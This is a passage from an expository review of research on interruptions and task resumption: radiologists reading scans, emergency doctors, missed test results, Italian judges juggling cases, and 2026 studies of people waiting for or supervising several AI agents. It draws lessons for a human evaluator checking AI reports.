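Most participants in the experiments so far were students, and the software returned them to the unfinished task when an interruption ended. An evaluator may have far more practice at her work than the students had at theirs, and she may have to resume it without prompting. Doctors are similar in both respects, since they have years of training in judging difficult material and sometimes never return to what they were doing, which was impossible in the laboratory tasks.

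### Searching a chest scan

In the best-controlled of the medical experiments, Williams and Drew (2017, *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*) tested 26 students without medical training instead of doctors. The students searched chest CT scans for nodules, small lumps that can indicate lung cancer. They scrolled through the 51 images in each scan and clicked on every nodule they found. The researchers had added 2 to 11 artificial nodules to each scan. In half of the 20 scans, the students had to stop after 30 to 60 seconds and judge whether ten equations were true, which took 38 seconds on average. They could then search for as long as they liked.

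Leaving out the time spent on equations, students searched for 197 seconds when interrupted and 183 seconds when not, a difference of 8 per cent. They missed 1.82 nodules per scan with an interruption and 1.89 without. The reported statistics make an increase of more than about 0.1 missed nodules per scan unlikely, so the failure to find an increase isn't just due to too little data.

An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. Williams and Drew divided the lungs into quarters and compared the last place a student looked before the equations with the first place afterwards. The two were in the same quarter 23 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. During ordinary searching, a student's gaze stayed in the same quarter from one moment to the next 72 per cent of the time. In the first 30 seconds after returning, about 45 per cent of students' looks fell on places they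 had already examined, compared with 41 per cent at the same point in uninterrupted searches. Students who re-examined more places also tended to lose more time.

Where students look first after an interruption may depend partly on where the equations are on the screen, so the 23 per cent figure doesn't prove that they had forgotten everything about their search. The rise in repeated looks is better evidence, and it suggests a smaller loss of memory that ended within half a minute.

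In a second experiment, 27 students searched 21 scans, a third without interruption, a third interrupted by the same easy equations and a third by harder ones. The easy equations took 41 seconds and the harder ones 66. Interruptions lengthened the search by 18 seconds on average, but excluding one extreme student reduced this to 11 seconds, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Searches took about as long with the harder equations as with the easy ones (150 and 148 seconds), and students missed the same number of nodules with both.

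This differs from the Tower of London task, where a hard sum slowed people more than easy sums did. Williams and Drew suggest that even easy equations stopped students from rehearsing where they had been looking, so harder ones couldn't disrupt them further. If they are right, an evaluator who wants to keep her place in a long table would have to mark the row or do nothing while she waits, because even light work would stop her from rehearsing her place.

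The students probably remained accurate because the nodules were still on the scan, and someone who loses track of a search can look again if there is time. Williams and Drew point out that radiologists often don't have that time. An evaluator who lost her place could likewise find a wrong figure by rereading the drug report, but she couldn't recover a forgotten conclusion of her own that way.

### Radiologists and a ringing telephone

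The same laboratory then tested 34 radiologists on real scans in two experiments, reported in *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* (Drew, Williams and colleagues, 2018). In the first, 18 radiologists worked through a list of 11 cases and dictated a report on each. Four cases contained something important that a radiologist had missed in practice. About three minutes into two of these four, the telephone rang, and a recorded voice asked the radiologist to find another patient on a different list and give a quick diagnosis. This took 2.2 minutes on average. An evaluator who turns to a second report while she waits for a subanswer is in a similar position.

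Radiologists spent an average of 11.1 minutes on the first case with a call and 8.8 minutes on a comparison case without one. The second call made no difference, with averages of 7.0 and 7.1 minutes. Drew and colleagues counted the interruption as starting only when the radiologist opened the other patient's scan, partly because some radiologists kept examining the original scan while they listened to the message, so some of the extra two minutes was probably the call itself. The second call was timed the same way but added no time, so the radiologists may have made up for it by spending less time on the scan.

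In the 30 seconds after returning from a call, radiologists looked less at the scan and more at the screen showing the report they were dictating than they did in cases without a call. No one had told them to consult the half-finished report, but Drew and colleagues think they were using it as a record of what they had already covered.

The experiment was too small to show whether the calls led to mistakes. After the first call, 8 of 18 radiologists reached the right diagnosis, compared with 11 of 18 on the comparison case. After the second call, 8 of 17 did, compared with 7 of 17. The three-person difference after the first call could easily be luck, but it could also reflect a harmful effect.

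The effect of a call looks much worse in one case, which showed a fractured breastbone. Only one of eight radiologists found the fracture when there was a call, compared with six of ten when there wasn't. Five of the eight never looked at the area around it, and neither did two of the ten. This would fit with calls making people skip a check, as interruptions did in UNRAVEL. But Drew and colleagues noticed the pattern only afterwards and urge caution about it. It may also be due to chance, since their percentages imply that radiologists did slightly better with a call on the other three cases, with about 56 per cent correct compared with 48 per cent without one.

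In the second experiment, a researcher asked 16 radiologists at a conference to fill in a short form in the middle of a case. This added no time, which may have been because the form took 1.6 minutes, less than the telephone task, because it involved no medical images, or because the scan stayed on the screen throughout. Drew and colleagues emphasise that the telephone task used the same kind of visual judgement as the case it interrupted. This is consistent with the earlier finding that relevant interruptions do less harm, because the second patient's scan was similar to the first but not relevant to it.

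Overall, the radiologists coped well. This may be because experts store their work in a more durable form, as the theory of long-term working memory holds, or because radiologists are so used to being interrupted. Drew and colleagues cite a finding that radiologists on call overnight take an average of 72 telephone calls in a 12-hour shift. Their participants also called the experimental interruptions mild. They said it was very hard to concentrate after more than one interruption, and that having to leave the room often made them restart a case, though none restarted a case in the experiment. Almost all had some coping strategy, but the strategies varied widely, even among colleagues at the same hospital, so experience apparently hadn't taught them one best method that evaluators could copy.

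### Tasks that look shorter after an interruption

In both scan experiments, closing one task returned people to the other. Westbrook, Coiera and colleagues (2010) studied what happens without that help in *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*. They followed 40 doctors around a teaching hospital's emergency department for 210 hours. The average task took less than a minute and a half. Interruptions came 6.6 times an hour and affected 11 per cent of tasks. Doctors did not return to 18.5 per cent of the tasks they had broken off.

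Interrupted tasks took longer than others. Resuming a task may take extra time, but longer tasks are also more likely to be interrupted, so interrupted tasks would be longer on average even if interruptions had no effect. Suppose interruptions arrive at random, 6.6 times an hour on average. A one-minute task then has about a 10 per cent chance of being interrupted, and a ten-minute task about a 67 per cent chance. If a doctor does equal numbers of the two, the interrupted tasks will average 8.8 minutes and the uninterrupted ones 3.4.

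Once Westbrook and colleagues corrected for this, the result reversed, and doctors seemed to finish interrupted tasks faster than they would have without the interruption. The researchers did not expect this, and they don't treat it as good news. They suggest that doctors may cut tasks short to make up for lost time, which could endanger patients. The Medical Xpress headline *Doctors interrupted at work give shorter and poorer care to patients* (2010) goes further than the study, which measured how long tasks took and whether doctors finished them, but not how well they did them.

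The shortening itself is also less certain than it may appear. Two of the researchers later returned to the problem with a colleague in *Detecting changes in task length due to task‐switching* (Walter, Brown and Dunsmuir, 2020). They report that the only earlier method of correction assumed that interruptions arrive at a constant rate whatever the doctor is doing, which is probably not true in emergency departments. If colleagues hold back while a doctor is busy with something long and delicate, fewer long tasks will be interrupted than a constant rate would produce, and the interrupted tasks will look shortened even if nobody hurried. The three researchers developed a version of the method that lets the rate vary.

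*Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018), a later study, gives better reason to worry about quality. It followed 36 emergency doctors for 120 hours, examined their prescribing, and found that interruptions were associated with errors. Busy periods might produce both, though, so an observational study like this can't establish that one causes the other.

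Studies of evaluators based on their work logs will have the same statistical problem. Difficult reports take longer and raise more subquestions, so they will contain more waits whether or not waiting slows anybody down. A simple comparison would make the waits appear to cause the delay. It could also hide the opposite problem, in which an evaluator feels behind after a wait and approves the rest of the report too quickly.

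### Whether unfinished work stays in mind

The 18.5 per cent of tasks that doctors left unfinished may include some that a colleague took over or that no longer needed doing. Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have returned to some tasks later. Many people would still find the figure surprising, because they believe we keep thinking about unfinished tasks until we deal with them. If that were true, an evaluator could rely on remembering her open questions.

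The psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. A year later, another psychologist, Maria Ovsiankina, reported that people tend to resume interrupted tasks when they can. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) pooled the later studies. Across 38 publications, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one, so they remembered unfinished work no better. The paper found more support for the tendency to resume, with people in 21 publications going back to interrupted tasks about 67 per cent of the time.

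Zeigarnik's calculation exaggerated the effect because she divided the number of interrupted tasks each person recalled by the number of completed ones, then averaged these ratios. Suppose one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four completed ones, and another recalls four and eight. Together they recall twelve of each, but their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, a false advantage of 25 per cent for interrupted tasks. With a safer method, Zeigarnik's ratio falls from 1.90 to 1.61, which is still far above what most later researchers found. Ghibellini and Meier suspect that her participants were unusually absorbed in their tasks, perhaps because professors had so much authority at the time.

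The rates in individual studies ran from 36 to 100 per cent, and the methods differed too much for the 67 per cent average to have an exact meaning. Some experimenters left people alone and watched whether they resumed the task. Others gave them something new to do and noted whether they resisted. The average therefore doesn't show that people abandon a third of what they leave unfinished.

Some of the individual findings are discouraging for evaluators. People were less likely to resume a task when the alternative resembled it, and an evaluator's alternative is often another report. In a study of 40 students, those who knew in advance that they would be paid resumed a puzzle less often than those who didn't, and evaluators are usually paid. A third study included patients with severe amnesia, some of whom resumed a puzzle they couldn't remember starting. They may have been bored, since they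 had 20 minutes to fill. But if seeing a task is enough to bring someone back to it, even one they don't remember, then an evaluator who closes the report before turning to other work removes the cue most likely to make her return.

### Test results that no one follows up

A doctor who orders a laboratory test is delegating a subquestion. For example, she might suspect an infection and order a blood test to check. She can't finish the diagnosis without the result, so she sees other patients while she waits. The result arrives hours or days later, usually in a list with many others, and she has to remember or look up why she ordered the test.

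Test results often go without follow-up. Callen, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *The safety implications of missed test results for hospitalised patients*, reviewed twelve studies and found that the share of tests not followed up ranged from 20 to 62 per cent for inpatients and from 1 to 75 per cent for emergency department patients. These ranges are too wide to show how common the problem is in general. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* attributes the variation partly to differences between clinics and in how researchers define follow-up. Studies that rely on written records can also count a result as missed when a doctor acted on it but didn't write that down.

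Test results go without follow-up for several reasons, and only some of them involve memory. Sometimes the result never reaches the person who needs it. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* describes a fault in the software that delivered positive results from a screening test for bowel cancer. When the test had been ordered under the name of a designated laboratory provider, the alert did not go to the patient's own doctor, and 29.9 per cent of these alerts had no timely follow-up, compared with 4.5 per cent of other alerts. After someone corrected the settings, the 29.9 per cent fell to 5.4 per cent almost at once. Training in how to resume a task would not have helped those doctors, because they never received the alerts.

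In other cases the result arrives but nobody opens it. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* (2020) found evidence that doctors at an Australian emergency department had acknowledged 70.6 per cent of 1,654 radiology reports on patients who had gone home. Many scans show nothing wrong, so not every unacknowledged report was a dangerous omission, but a doctor can't know whether a report shows a problem without looking at it.

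A doctor may also open a result and then do nothing about it, or do the wrong thing. This failure is the closest to those in the laboratory experiments. She no longer has the suspicion that made her order the test, so a mildly abnormal number that would have alarmed her on Monday seems unimportant on Thursday. Reviews of missed results can identify cases where she does nothing, but mostly not those where she acts on a poorer understanding than she had before, because the record shows that somebody followed the result up.

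It is much easier to detect that an evaluator hasn't returned to a subanswer than that she has returned badly. Software can list every subanswer that nobody has opened, but it can't check whether she read one with her original doubt in mind. In medicine, even failures to return have been hard to prevent. *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* (2007) surveyed primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system and found that almost a third had, in the previous two weeks, seen a patient whose treatment a missed result had delayed in a clinically important way. The same system later reorganised its primary care into teams, but Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024) found in *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* that missed follow-ups fell only briefly for most of the cancer tests they examined. They call the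 problem intractable in most health systems.

Hospitals have some difficulties that an evaluator may not face. Callen and colleagues found that missed results were a particular problem when patients moved between places of care. Doctors also hand over to colleagues at the end of a shift. An evaluator with a single report can keep it until she is finished, and she is unlikely to forget it altogether because somebody is expecting her verdict.

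She is more likely to lose one of its parts. Two of her three subanswers come back and look fine, the third is slow, and she has a deadline, so she approves the report. Hospitals do something similar when they send patients home with tests still pending. Darragh, Bodley and colleagues report in *A Systematic Review of Interventions to Follow-Up Test Results Pending at Discharge* that 30 to 40 per cent of those tests return results that could call for a change in treatment, often without the doctor knowing. If the evaluator's third subanswer shows that the 9-point figure isn't in the cited source, it will arrive in the file of a case she has closed, whereas in a laboratory experiment she would still have had the case in front of her.

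## Italian judges who work on many cases at once

A judge is less likely than an emergency doctor to drop an unfinished task, because a lawsuit stays on the court's books until it ends. While one case waits for its next hearing, the judge opens others, much as an evaluator might start a second report while an assistant checks something in the first. Economists have studied how this affects the length of cases in the labour courts of Milan and Rome. Some of the delay would occur even if the judge never forgot anything.

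### The arithmetic of alternating

Suppose a judge has two cases that each need two days of work. If she finishes one before starting the other, they end on days 2 and 4, an average of 3. If she alternates daily, the first case ends a day later, on day 3, and the second still ends on day 4, so the average rises to 3.5. *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (Bray, Coviello and colleagues, 2016) uses the same example with hearings in place of days.

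Longer cases lose more. Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2012), in *Time Allocation and Task Juggling*, give the figures for two ten-day cases, which take 15 days on average in turn and 19.5 when alternated. We can then add a cost of resuming by assuming, purely for illustration, that the judge needs a quarter of a day to get back into a case each time she returns to it:

| Length of each case | Average finish, in turn | Average finish, alternated daily | Alternated, with a quarter of a day to resume |
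|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | day 3 | day 3.5 | day 3.9 |
| 10 days | day 15 | day 19.5 | day 23.9 |

With ten-day cases, resuming adds 4.4 days to the average, about as much as the alternation itself. Alternating between cases of equal length always less than doubles the average, however many cases there are, and never delays the last one, because the total work stays the same. Resuming adds work, so the second ten-day case ends halfway through day 25 instead of on day 20, and the delay it causes has no upper limit if the judge switches often enough or forgets enough.

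This example assumes that the judge could have kept working on the first case, but an evaluator who has sent off a subquestion often can't. Suppose she has two reports, and each needs an hour of work, a two-hour wait for a subanswer, and another hour of work. If she sits idle during the waits, she finishes the reports after four and eight hours. If she starts the second report during the first wait, she finishes them after four and five. Working during the wait is clearly worthwhile here, even if she needs several minutes to resume. But she delays the first report if she keeps opening new ones after its subanswer has arrived. If she begins four reports before going back to any of them, she finishes the first after five hours instead of four.

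### Milan's growing stock of open cases

Coviello and colleagues used the records of 21 judges at the Milan labour court from 2000 to 2005. Over that period, the average judge's open cases rose from about 150 to more than 300. A case counted as open if it had had a first hearing but was not yet completed. The time from first hearing to completion also rose. Italian law requires these judges to open every case within 60 days of receiving it, and the judges told the researchers that they also felt pressure to show the parties they were working on each case. An evaluator may feel similar pressure if several teams are waiting for her verdicts and each wants to hear that she has started.

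The paper's model, which Coviello and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014, has a worker divide her effort equally among all her open cases. If c is the number of cases she could finish per month by working on them in turn, n the number she opens per month and d the number she finishes, then

d/c − ln d = n/c − ln n

A judge who can finish ten cases a month, and opens ten, finishes ten. If she opens twelve, she finishes only about 8.2, according to the equation. She works as much as before and forgets nothing, but more and more of her work is in unfinished cases. After a year she has about 45 open cases, and a case she opens then will take five and a half months.

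The equation fits the Milan records almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98, but this is a weak test of the theory. The judge's capacity appears on both sides of the equation, and the two sides are nearly equal whenever she opens and finishes cases at similar rates, whether or not the theory is right. The fit would still be close for a judge whose number of open cases grows by a few per quarter.

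The records alone also can't show that having more cases open causes delay, because a slow judge accumulates open cases by being slow. To address this, Ichino, Persico and Coviello (2015), in *The inefficiency of worker time use*, compare each judge with herself at different times, which removes any fixed difference in ability, and use the lottery that assigns the court's cases. Bray and colleagues explain that the method relies on differences in how difficult a judge's cases are. A judge who happens to draw hard cases presumably still has more of them open when the next ones arrive, through no choice of her own. Ichino and colleagues estimate that 1 per cent more juggling makes cases last 2 per cent longer. If that held for larger changes, the cases of a judge who juggled 10 per cent more would last about a fifth longer.

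The estimate depends on the assumption that hard cases delay the others by being open at the same time, and not simply by using up the judge's hours. Critics in the Italian judiciary objected, more practically, that judges could not work on fewer cases at once even if they wanted to.

### Booking the hearings together in Rome

The presiding judge of one section of Rome's labour appeal court heard about the Milan results at a workshop in 2009 and offered to try working on fewer cases at a time. She persuaded the five other judges in her section to join her.

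Until then, the court's judges had booked one hearing at a time. If a case needed another, it went to the end of the calendar, usually about nine months away, and the judge saw more than 500 other cases in between. From January 2011, the six judges estimated how many hearings each new case would need, usually two to four, and booked them all together, at least six weeks apart so that the lawyers could prepare. A case then waited in the long queue only once, unless the judge had underestimated. Judges still had other cases open between hearings, so the change reduced but did not end their working on many cases at once.

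According to Bray and colleagues, working on open cases before starting new ones should help if a case is more likely to end with each successive hearing. In Rome, a first hearing ended the case 29 per cent of the time, a second 37 per cent, a third 45 per cent and a fourth 50 per cent. If the percentages had fallen because cases that survived several hearings tended to be hard, the judges would have done better to work on newer cases. Our evaluator's reports could be of either type. The drug report needs three subanswers and is nearer a verdict after each, so she should return to it before opening another. It may be better to delay a report in which every subanswer raises two new questions.

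Bray and colleagues compared the six judges with the 44 in the court's other sections and estimated that the new schedule shortened the average case by 111 days, or 12 per cent. The average wait for a hearing rose for both groups, from 333 to 356 days for the six judges and from 264 to 336 days for the others, and the estimate comes from the difference between these increases. Similarly, the share of hearings that ended a case hardly changed for the six judges, going from 38.4 to 39.5 per cent, but fell from 38.7 to about 31 per cent for the others.

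The result therefore depends on whether the six would have deteriorated like their colleagues if they had kept the old schedule. There is some evidence that they would have, since the two groups followed similar trends before 2011. Bray and colleagues also reran the comparison 10,000 times with randomly chosen judges in place of the six, and in the more cautious version only 368 of the reruns produced stronger effects on both measures.

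However, the two groups' workloads seem to have diverged. By the paper's totals, the other sections dealt with about two thirds more cases per year after the change than before, while the six judges dealt with about 6 per cent more. A longer queue would have slowed the other judges whatever schedule they followed. The share of hearings that end a case should depend less on the queue, but busier judges may get less done in each hearing. Some of the 111 days may therefore have come from the difference in workload.

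In a second trial, described in *Alleviating Court Congestion*, Azaria, Ronen and Shamir (2023) adapted methods from operations management to the Jerusalem District Court in Israel without giving it more resources. They estimate that the part of the process they changed became 46.1 per cent shorter. This makes it more believable that courts can save a lot of time by reorganising their work, though it doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer cases open.

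### How much of the delay is forgetting

The Rome trial changed the order in which judges worked and cut the usual gap between hearings from nine months to six weeks. Either change could have shortened the cases. Finishing old cases before opening new ones helps even a judge with a perfect memory, as in the two-day example. A shorter gap helps because the judge has less to reread. Bray and colleagues write that a judge who came back after nine months would always have forgotten the case and had to spend much of the hearing rereading her notes. Hearings averaged only 20 minutes, which left little time for this.

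The researchers had not expected the new schedule to affect memory, but about a year into the trial, the six judges reported forgetting fewer of the facts. This is weak evidence because the judges knew which schedule they were on, although nobody had been looking for the effect.

Bray and colleagues also tried to measure forgetting directly, by testing whether a longer gap between hearings makes a judge less likely to finish a case. Judges may return sooner to cases that are almost over, which would bias a simple comparison, so the researchers used only the differences in waiting time that came from how full the judge's docket was at the previous hearing. Longer gaps made judges less likely to finish in six of eight types of case, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. In health and safety cases, each extra day lowered the chance of finishing by 0.76 percentage points. A second hearing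 ends a case 37 per cent of the time on average, so at that rate about fifty extra days would bring the chance to zero, yet judges regularly finished cases after gaps of many months. The effect may level off quickly, as forgetting does in the laboratory. Or judges with full dockets may get less done for other reasons, such as haste, which this method would count as forgetting.

The Milan records are also inconclusive about forgetting. Coviello and colleagues extend their model with a penalty for forgetting that grows the longer a case stays open. The estimated penalty is positive and statistically significant, but adding it leaves the R² unchanged to two decimal places because the model already fitted very closely without it.

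The clearest description of judges having to reconstruct a case comes from Ireland. According to the OECD, judges at the Irish Court of Appeal may write a judgement months or even a year after the hearing, and often have to reread the court papers and their own notes first. The OECD suggests scheduling the writing soon after the hearing, while the case is still fresh. The rereading is needed only because of the delay, since the judge has already heard everything and learns nothing new during the wait. The OECD gives no figure for how long the rereading takes.

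Judges probably lose time to forgetting, but nobody has established how much. Good notes would reduce only the part of the evaluator's delay that comes from forgetting. If she has six reports open and takes them in rotation, most will finish late even if her notes are perfect. The same is presumably true of someone who supervises several AI agents and answers whichever agent reports next.

### What appeals can say about quality

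Both groups of researchers used appeals as a sign of bad decisions, reasoning that a party who receives an unfair ruling is more likely to challenge it. In Milan, Ichino and colleagues found no sign by this measure that working on many cases at once made rulings worse. In Rome, Bray and colleagues report that appeals against the six judges' rulings fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to those against the other judges' rulings, and they take this as evidence that shorter gaps improved the rulings.

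The Rome figures don't justify much confidence in that. Before the change, parties appealed to the supreme court in 11.4 per cent of the six judges' cases and 7.8 per cent of their colleagues'. Afterwards the rates were about 1.4 and 1.5 per cent. The whole court is very unlikely to have improved so much in a year. The appeals data cover only cases that ended before February 2012, so many appeals against the latest rulings had probably not been filed or recorded yet. Losing most of the appeals from both groups lowers the rate by more percentage points in the group that started higher. If the six judges' rate had fallen in the same proportion as their colleagues', it would have reached 2.2 per cent, so less than one point of the drop is left to attribute to the new schedule. Analyses that adjust for the type of case or for differences between judges give reductions of 1.5 to 2.5 points, but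 they have the same problem because they also compare percentage points.

The new schedule also had little time to work. The median case took almost 1.8 years, and the appeals data end 13 months after the trial began, so most of the rulings in them must have concerned cases that started under the old system.

Even with better data, appeals would be a poor measure of an evaluator's mistakes. A party decides whether to appeal partly by what it stands to gain and what the appeal will cost, and a judge who forgot an argument may still reach the right result. Appeals also have a bias that matters more for oversight than for courts, because every lawsuit has a loser with a reason to complain, whichever way the judge errs. If the evaluator wrongly rejects the drug report, the team that built the AI system may well object, but if she forgets her doubt about the hospital and approves the report, the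 team has no reason to object.

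## People waiting for AI agents to finish

People who hand work to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without further instructions, often get the result within minutes, whereas the judges in Rome went back to a case after nine months. Several studies from 2026 describe what people do while they wait and how well they judge the result. Many of the participants were programmers, and there are good records from long before AI agents of how programmers resumed their work.

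### How programmers resumed before they had agents

In 2005, two research teams recorded 85 programmers' activity in their editing software over 9,899 sessions. Parnin and Rugaber used these records in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* to study how programmers return to interrupted work. They counted a new session after at least 15 minutes without activity in the software, and measured the time from the start of the session to the first change in the code. Unlike the resumption lag in the video-recorder experiments, this measure ends with real work, so it is a better guide to an evaluator who may scroll through a report for some time before she decides anything.

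Programmers made their first change within a minute in only 10 per cent of the sessions that contained any changes. In about 30 per cent, it took them more than half an hour. The records don't show whether a programmer was returning to an old task or planning a new one, so Parnin and Rugaber treat these figures as an upper bound on the time spent resuming. According to *Programmer Interrupted*, which draws on much the same data, people usually say it takes at least 15 minutes to get back into programming. The recordings can't confirm that, for the same reason.

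When programmers resumed work, their first change was somewhere new in 83 per cent of the 1,213 sessions with detailed enough records. In 7.5 per cent, they returned to the last piece of code they had changed without looking anywhere else, and in about 10 per cent they looked at other code first and then came back. They started editing within a minute in 35 per cent of the sessions in which they continued where they had left off, but in only 16 per cent of those in which they visited other code first, typically in several places. Software that returns the evaluator to the page she left will therefore help her, but her next step will often be on another page, such as the table of results by hospital.

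Programmers also consulted lists of tasks or known bugs in 9 per cent of sessions, lists of errors in another 9 per cent, and the history of earlier changes in 4 per cent. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media. But few used the software designed for this purpose. In October 2008, 10,311 users of one popular editor opened its task list, and 11 used it to record a subtask. A structured form for open questions in an evaluation tool could easily go largely unused too, and evaluators might make more use of a blank box beside the report.

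### How long people wait now

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. The interviewees found the waits hard to predict, and one said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The researchers then had 16 people use agents to make short videos or small web tools, and logged 119 waits. The median wait was 76 seconds when participants used the ordinary software and 72 seconds when they also had a side chat, which the researchers had built to give them something useful to do.

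Each participant did two tasks of about 15 minutes, with nearly four waits per task. If the average wait was close to the median, people spent roughly 30 per cent of their working time waiting. These were small tasks, so an evaluator's waits may well be longer. Some agents that compile research reports take so long that the software tells users to leave and notifies them when the report is ready.

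But even 75 seconds is longer than any wait in the video-recorder experiments. By the memory-for-goals model's estimate, it is also roughly long enough for the evaluator to forget her doubt about the hospital if nothing reminds her of it.

Reading an agent's output can take much longer than waiting for it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Adults read about 5.3 tokens a second, so an agent that writes for 75 seconds produces between 8 and 11 minutes of reading. Much of this is intermediate output that few people read in full. But an evaluator who carefully reads a long subanswer is away from her own argument for ten minutes, although the log shows a wait of only 75 seconds.

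### Staying with the task during the wait

Most of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed had tried both watching the agent and doing something else while it worked. Ten often watched to catch mistakes, but this tended to feel like wasted time, and they found the agent's running account of its reasoning hard to follow. One reported regularly missing the moment the agent finished despite watching for it. Eleven switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media, where they sometimes stayed longer than they meant to.

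The side chat was an attempt to make staying worthwhile. It sat next to the agent's window and had access to everything the agent was doing, but couldn't change any of it. People could ask it questions, draft their next instruction or store an idea for later. It also listed choices the agent had made that the user hadn't specified, and suggested directions the work could take. Each participant did one task with the side chat and one without. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7:

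| Measure | Without side chat | With side chat |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away from the task while waiting" | 6 | 3 |
| Made progress while the agent was working | 2 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5 |
| Noticed choices the AI made unasked | 5 | 6 |

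The last two differences in ratings were not statistically significant, but the others were. The 35 per cent figure probably understates how much people's attention wandered, because it leaves out time spent in other programs and on phones. One participant picked up a phone to keep the agent visible on the computer screen.

The doubling of mental demand is a drawback. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking, which was about the task itself, but they also had to work out what the suggestions meant and how they related to what the agent was doing. One participant described following up a suggestion and then seeing another appear about the next step. Participants had only one session to get used to the tool, so the effort might shrink with use. The benefits might shrink too, because five participants said the tool's novelty had made them more engaged.

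For an evaluator, the list of choices the agent made without being asked looks like the most valuable part. If an agent misread her question about the registered plan as being about the main outcome instead of the dropouts, the side chat could show her this after 20 seconds, and she could correct the question before getting a reassuring answer to the wrong one. Six participants reported catching unwanted decisions this way while the agent was still working. The survey doesn't confirm that people noticed more such choices overall, though with 16 participants it could have missed a moderate improvement.

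Pu and colleagues did not measure whether participants judged the agent's work more accurately. Participants rated their own performance about the same in both conditions, and nobody graded the videos or web tools. People can feel more involved and make more progress without getting better at noticing problems.

The older experiments give reasons to expect that a side chat about the drug report would both help and harm the evaluator. It keeps her on the same subject, which should make the wait less disruptive, but she could confuse what she reads there with the report. If the chat offers something to read as soon as the wait begins, she also loses the kind of quiet seconds that helped the interrupted SAT readers. Pu and colleagues cite research in which deliberate delays encouraged people to reflect and to rely less on AI. The evaluator could get some of the benefit of both the pause and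 the chat by writing down her doubt before opening the chat.

### Whether leaving means monitoring two things

Pu and colleagues argue that the standard account of interruption doesn't quite fit these waits. On that account, a person switches from one task to another, and most of the disruption comes when they return to the first. But an agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, so someone who answers email while waiting has to monitor both the email and the agent. Six participants described having to break off a side task to see whether the agent needed them, and one said of this constant checking that "your vigilance is everywhere".

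The laboratory experiments couldn't have revealed this problem, because their software prompted people when it was time to return. The observation is sound, but McFarlane anticipated it in 1998.

It is still compatible with the standard account. In the memory-for-goals model, "check on the agent" is one more intention that fades unless the person keeps retrieving it. The person has to take attention away from the email to do that, or else leave the agent waiting. Under the model, checking could also help, since every glance at the agent is a chance to rehearse the suspended task. But someone who glances at a progress indicator mostly rehearses whether the agent has finished, so the evaluator could check ten times in an hour and still forget why the hospital mattered.

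A reliable alert would help to separate the two problems. If people suffer mainly from having to monitor the agent, an alert that it has finished or got stuck should remove most of the burden, but if they suffer mainly from having lost their train of thought, they would still have to reconstruct it after the alert. Pu and colleagues didn't make this comparison or time how quickly people resumed, so their evidence that divided monitoring is important comes from what participants told them.

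Without an alert, the evaluator has to choose how often to check on the agent. If she checks every ten minutes and the agent stops at a random moment, she finds out five minutes late on average. Checking every five minutes halves the average delay but doubles how often she interrupts whatever else she is doing.

### Supervising several agents at once

Many programmers fill the wait for one agent by starting another. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who had done this. The developers estimated that they spent 45 per cent of their coding time running several AI sessions at once, 49 per cent running one session, and 6 per cent working without AI. Three simultaneous sessions was the most common arrangement. One developer said that programmers used to be idle while their code compiled, but that running five or six agents meant answering questions almost continuously.

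All 14 developers found it taxing. One could concentrate on the details of one window, but on returning to another couldn't remember or find the instructions given there. Developers watched for agents that had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unexpectedly long. They were most likely to miss the questions and errors, which required an immediate response, and sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer for some time. An evaluator's wait could likewise last far longer than the agent's work if the agent asked which version of the registered plan she meant and she didn't notice.

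Long and colleagues built a tool to help with this, also called ParallelPilot. It works out which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a record and summary of each session, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. In a trial, 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete six similar ones without it. With the tool, they completed an average of 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2, and 63 per cent more tasks per minute. At their busiest, they ran 3.3 agents at once, compared with 2.3 without it. Their ratings of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of the effort of keeping track fell from 4.6 to 2.8.

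This suggests that monitoring is a substantial part of the burden, as Pu and colleagues believe. Participants also said that switching between sessions disrupted their focus less with the tool. But the tool changed planning and record-keeping as well as alerts, so the trial can't show how much the alerts contributed. Participants also watched a short video about supervising parallel work before they used the tool, which may account for part of the gain. Six of the eight who had the tool first said they still applied what they had learned after they stopped using it, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true one.

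The increase in speed is also weak evidence of how well participants supervised the agents. The researchers checked that completed tasks had actually changed the code, but participants didn't have to review the code or merge it into a larger project. An evaluator who approved 63 per cent more reports in an hour might be doing her job better or considerably worse.

Participants reported no clear improvement in controlling agents or checking their work, the part of supervision most relevant here. Their sense of control rose from 3.9 to 4.3 and their success in redirecting agents from 3.9 to 4.1, but neither change was statistically significant. Nine of the 16 thought the agents' work was equally easy to verify either way, and the rest were almost evenly divided. A trial of this size could miss a small benefit, but it did find large differences in the same participants' answers to the questions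 about tracking.

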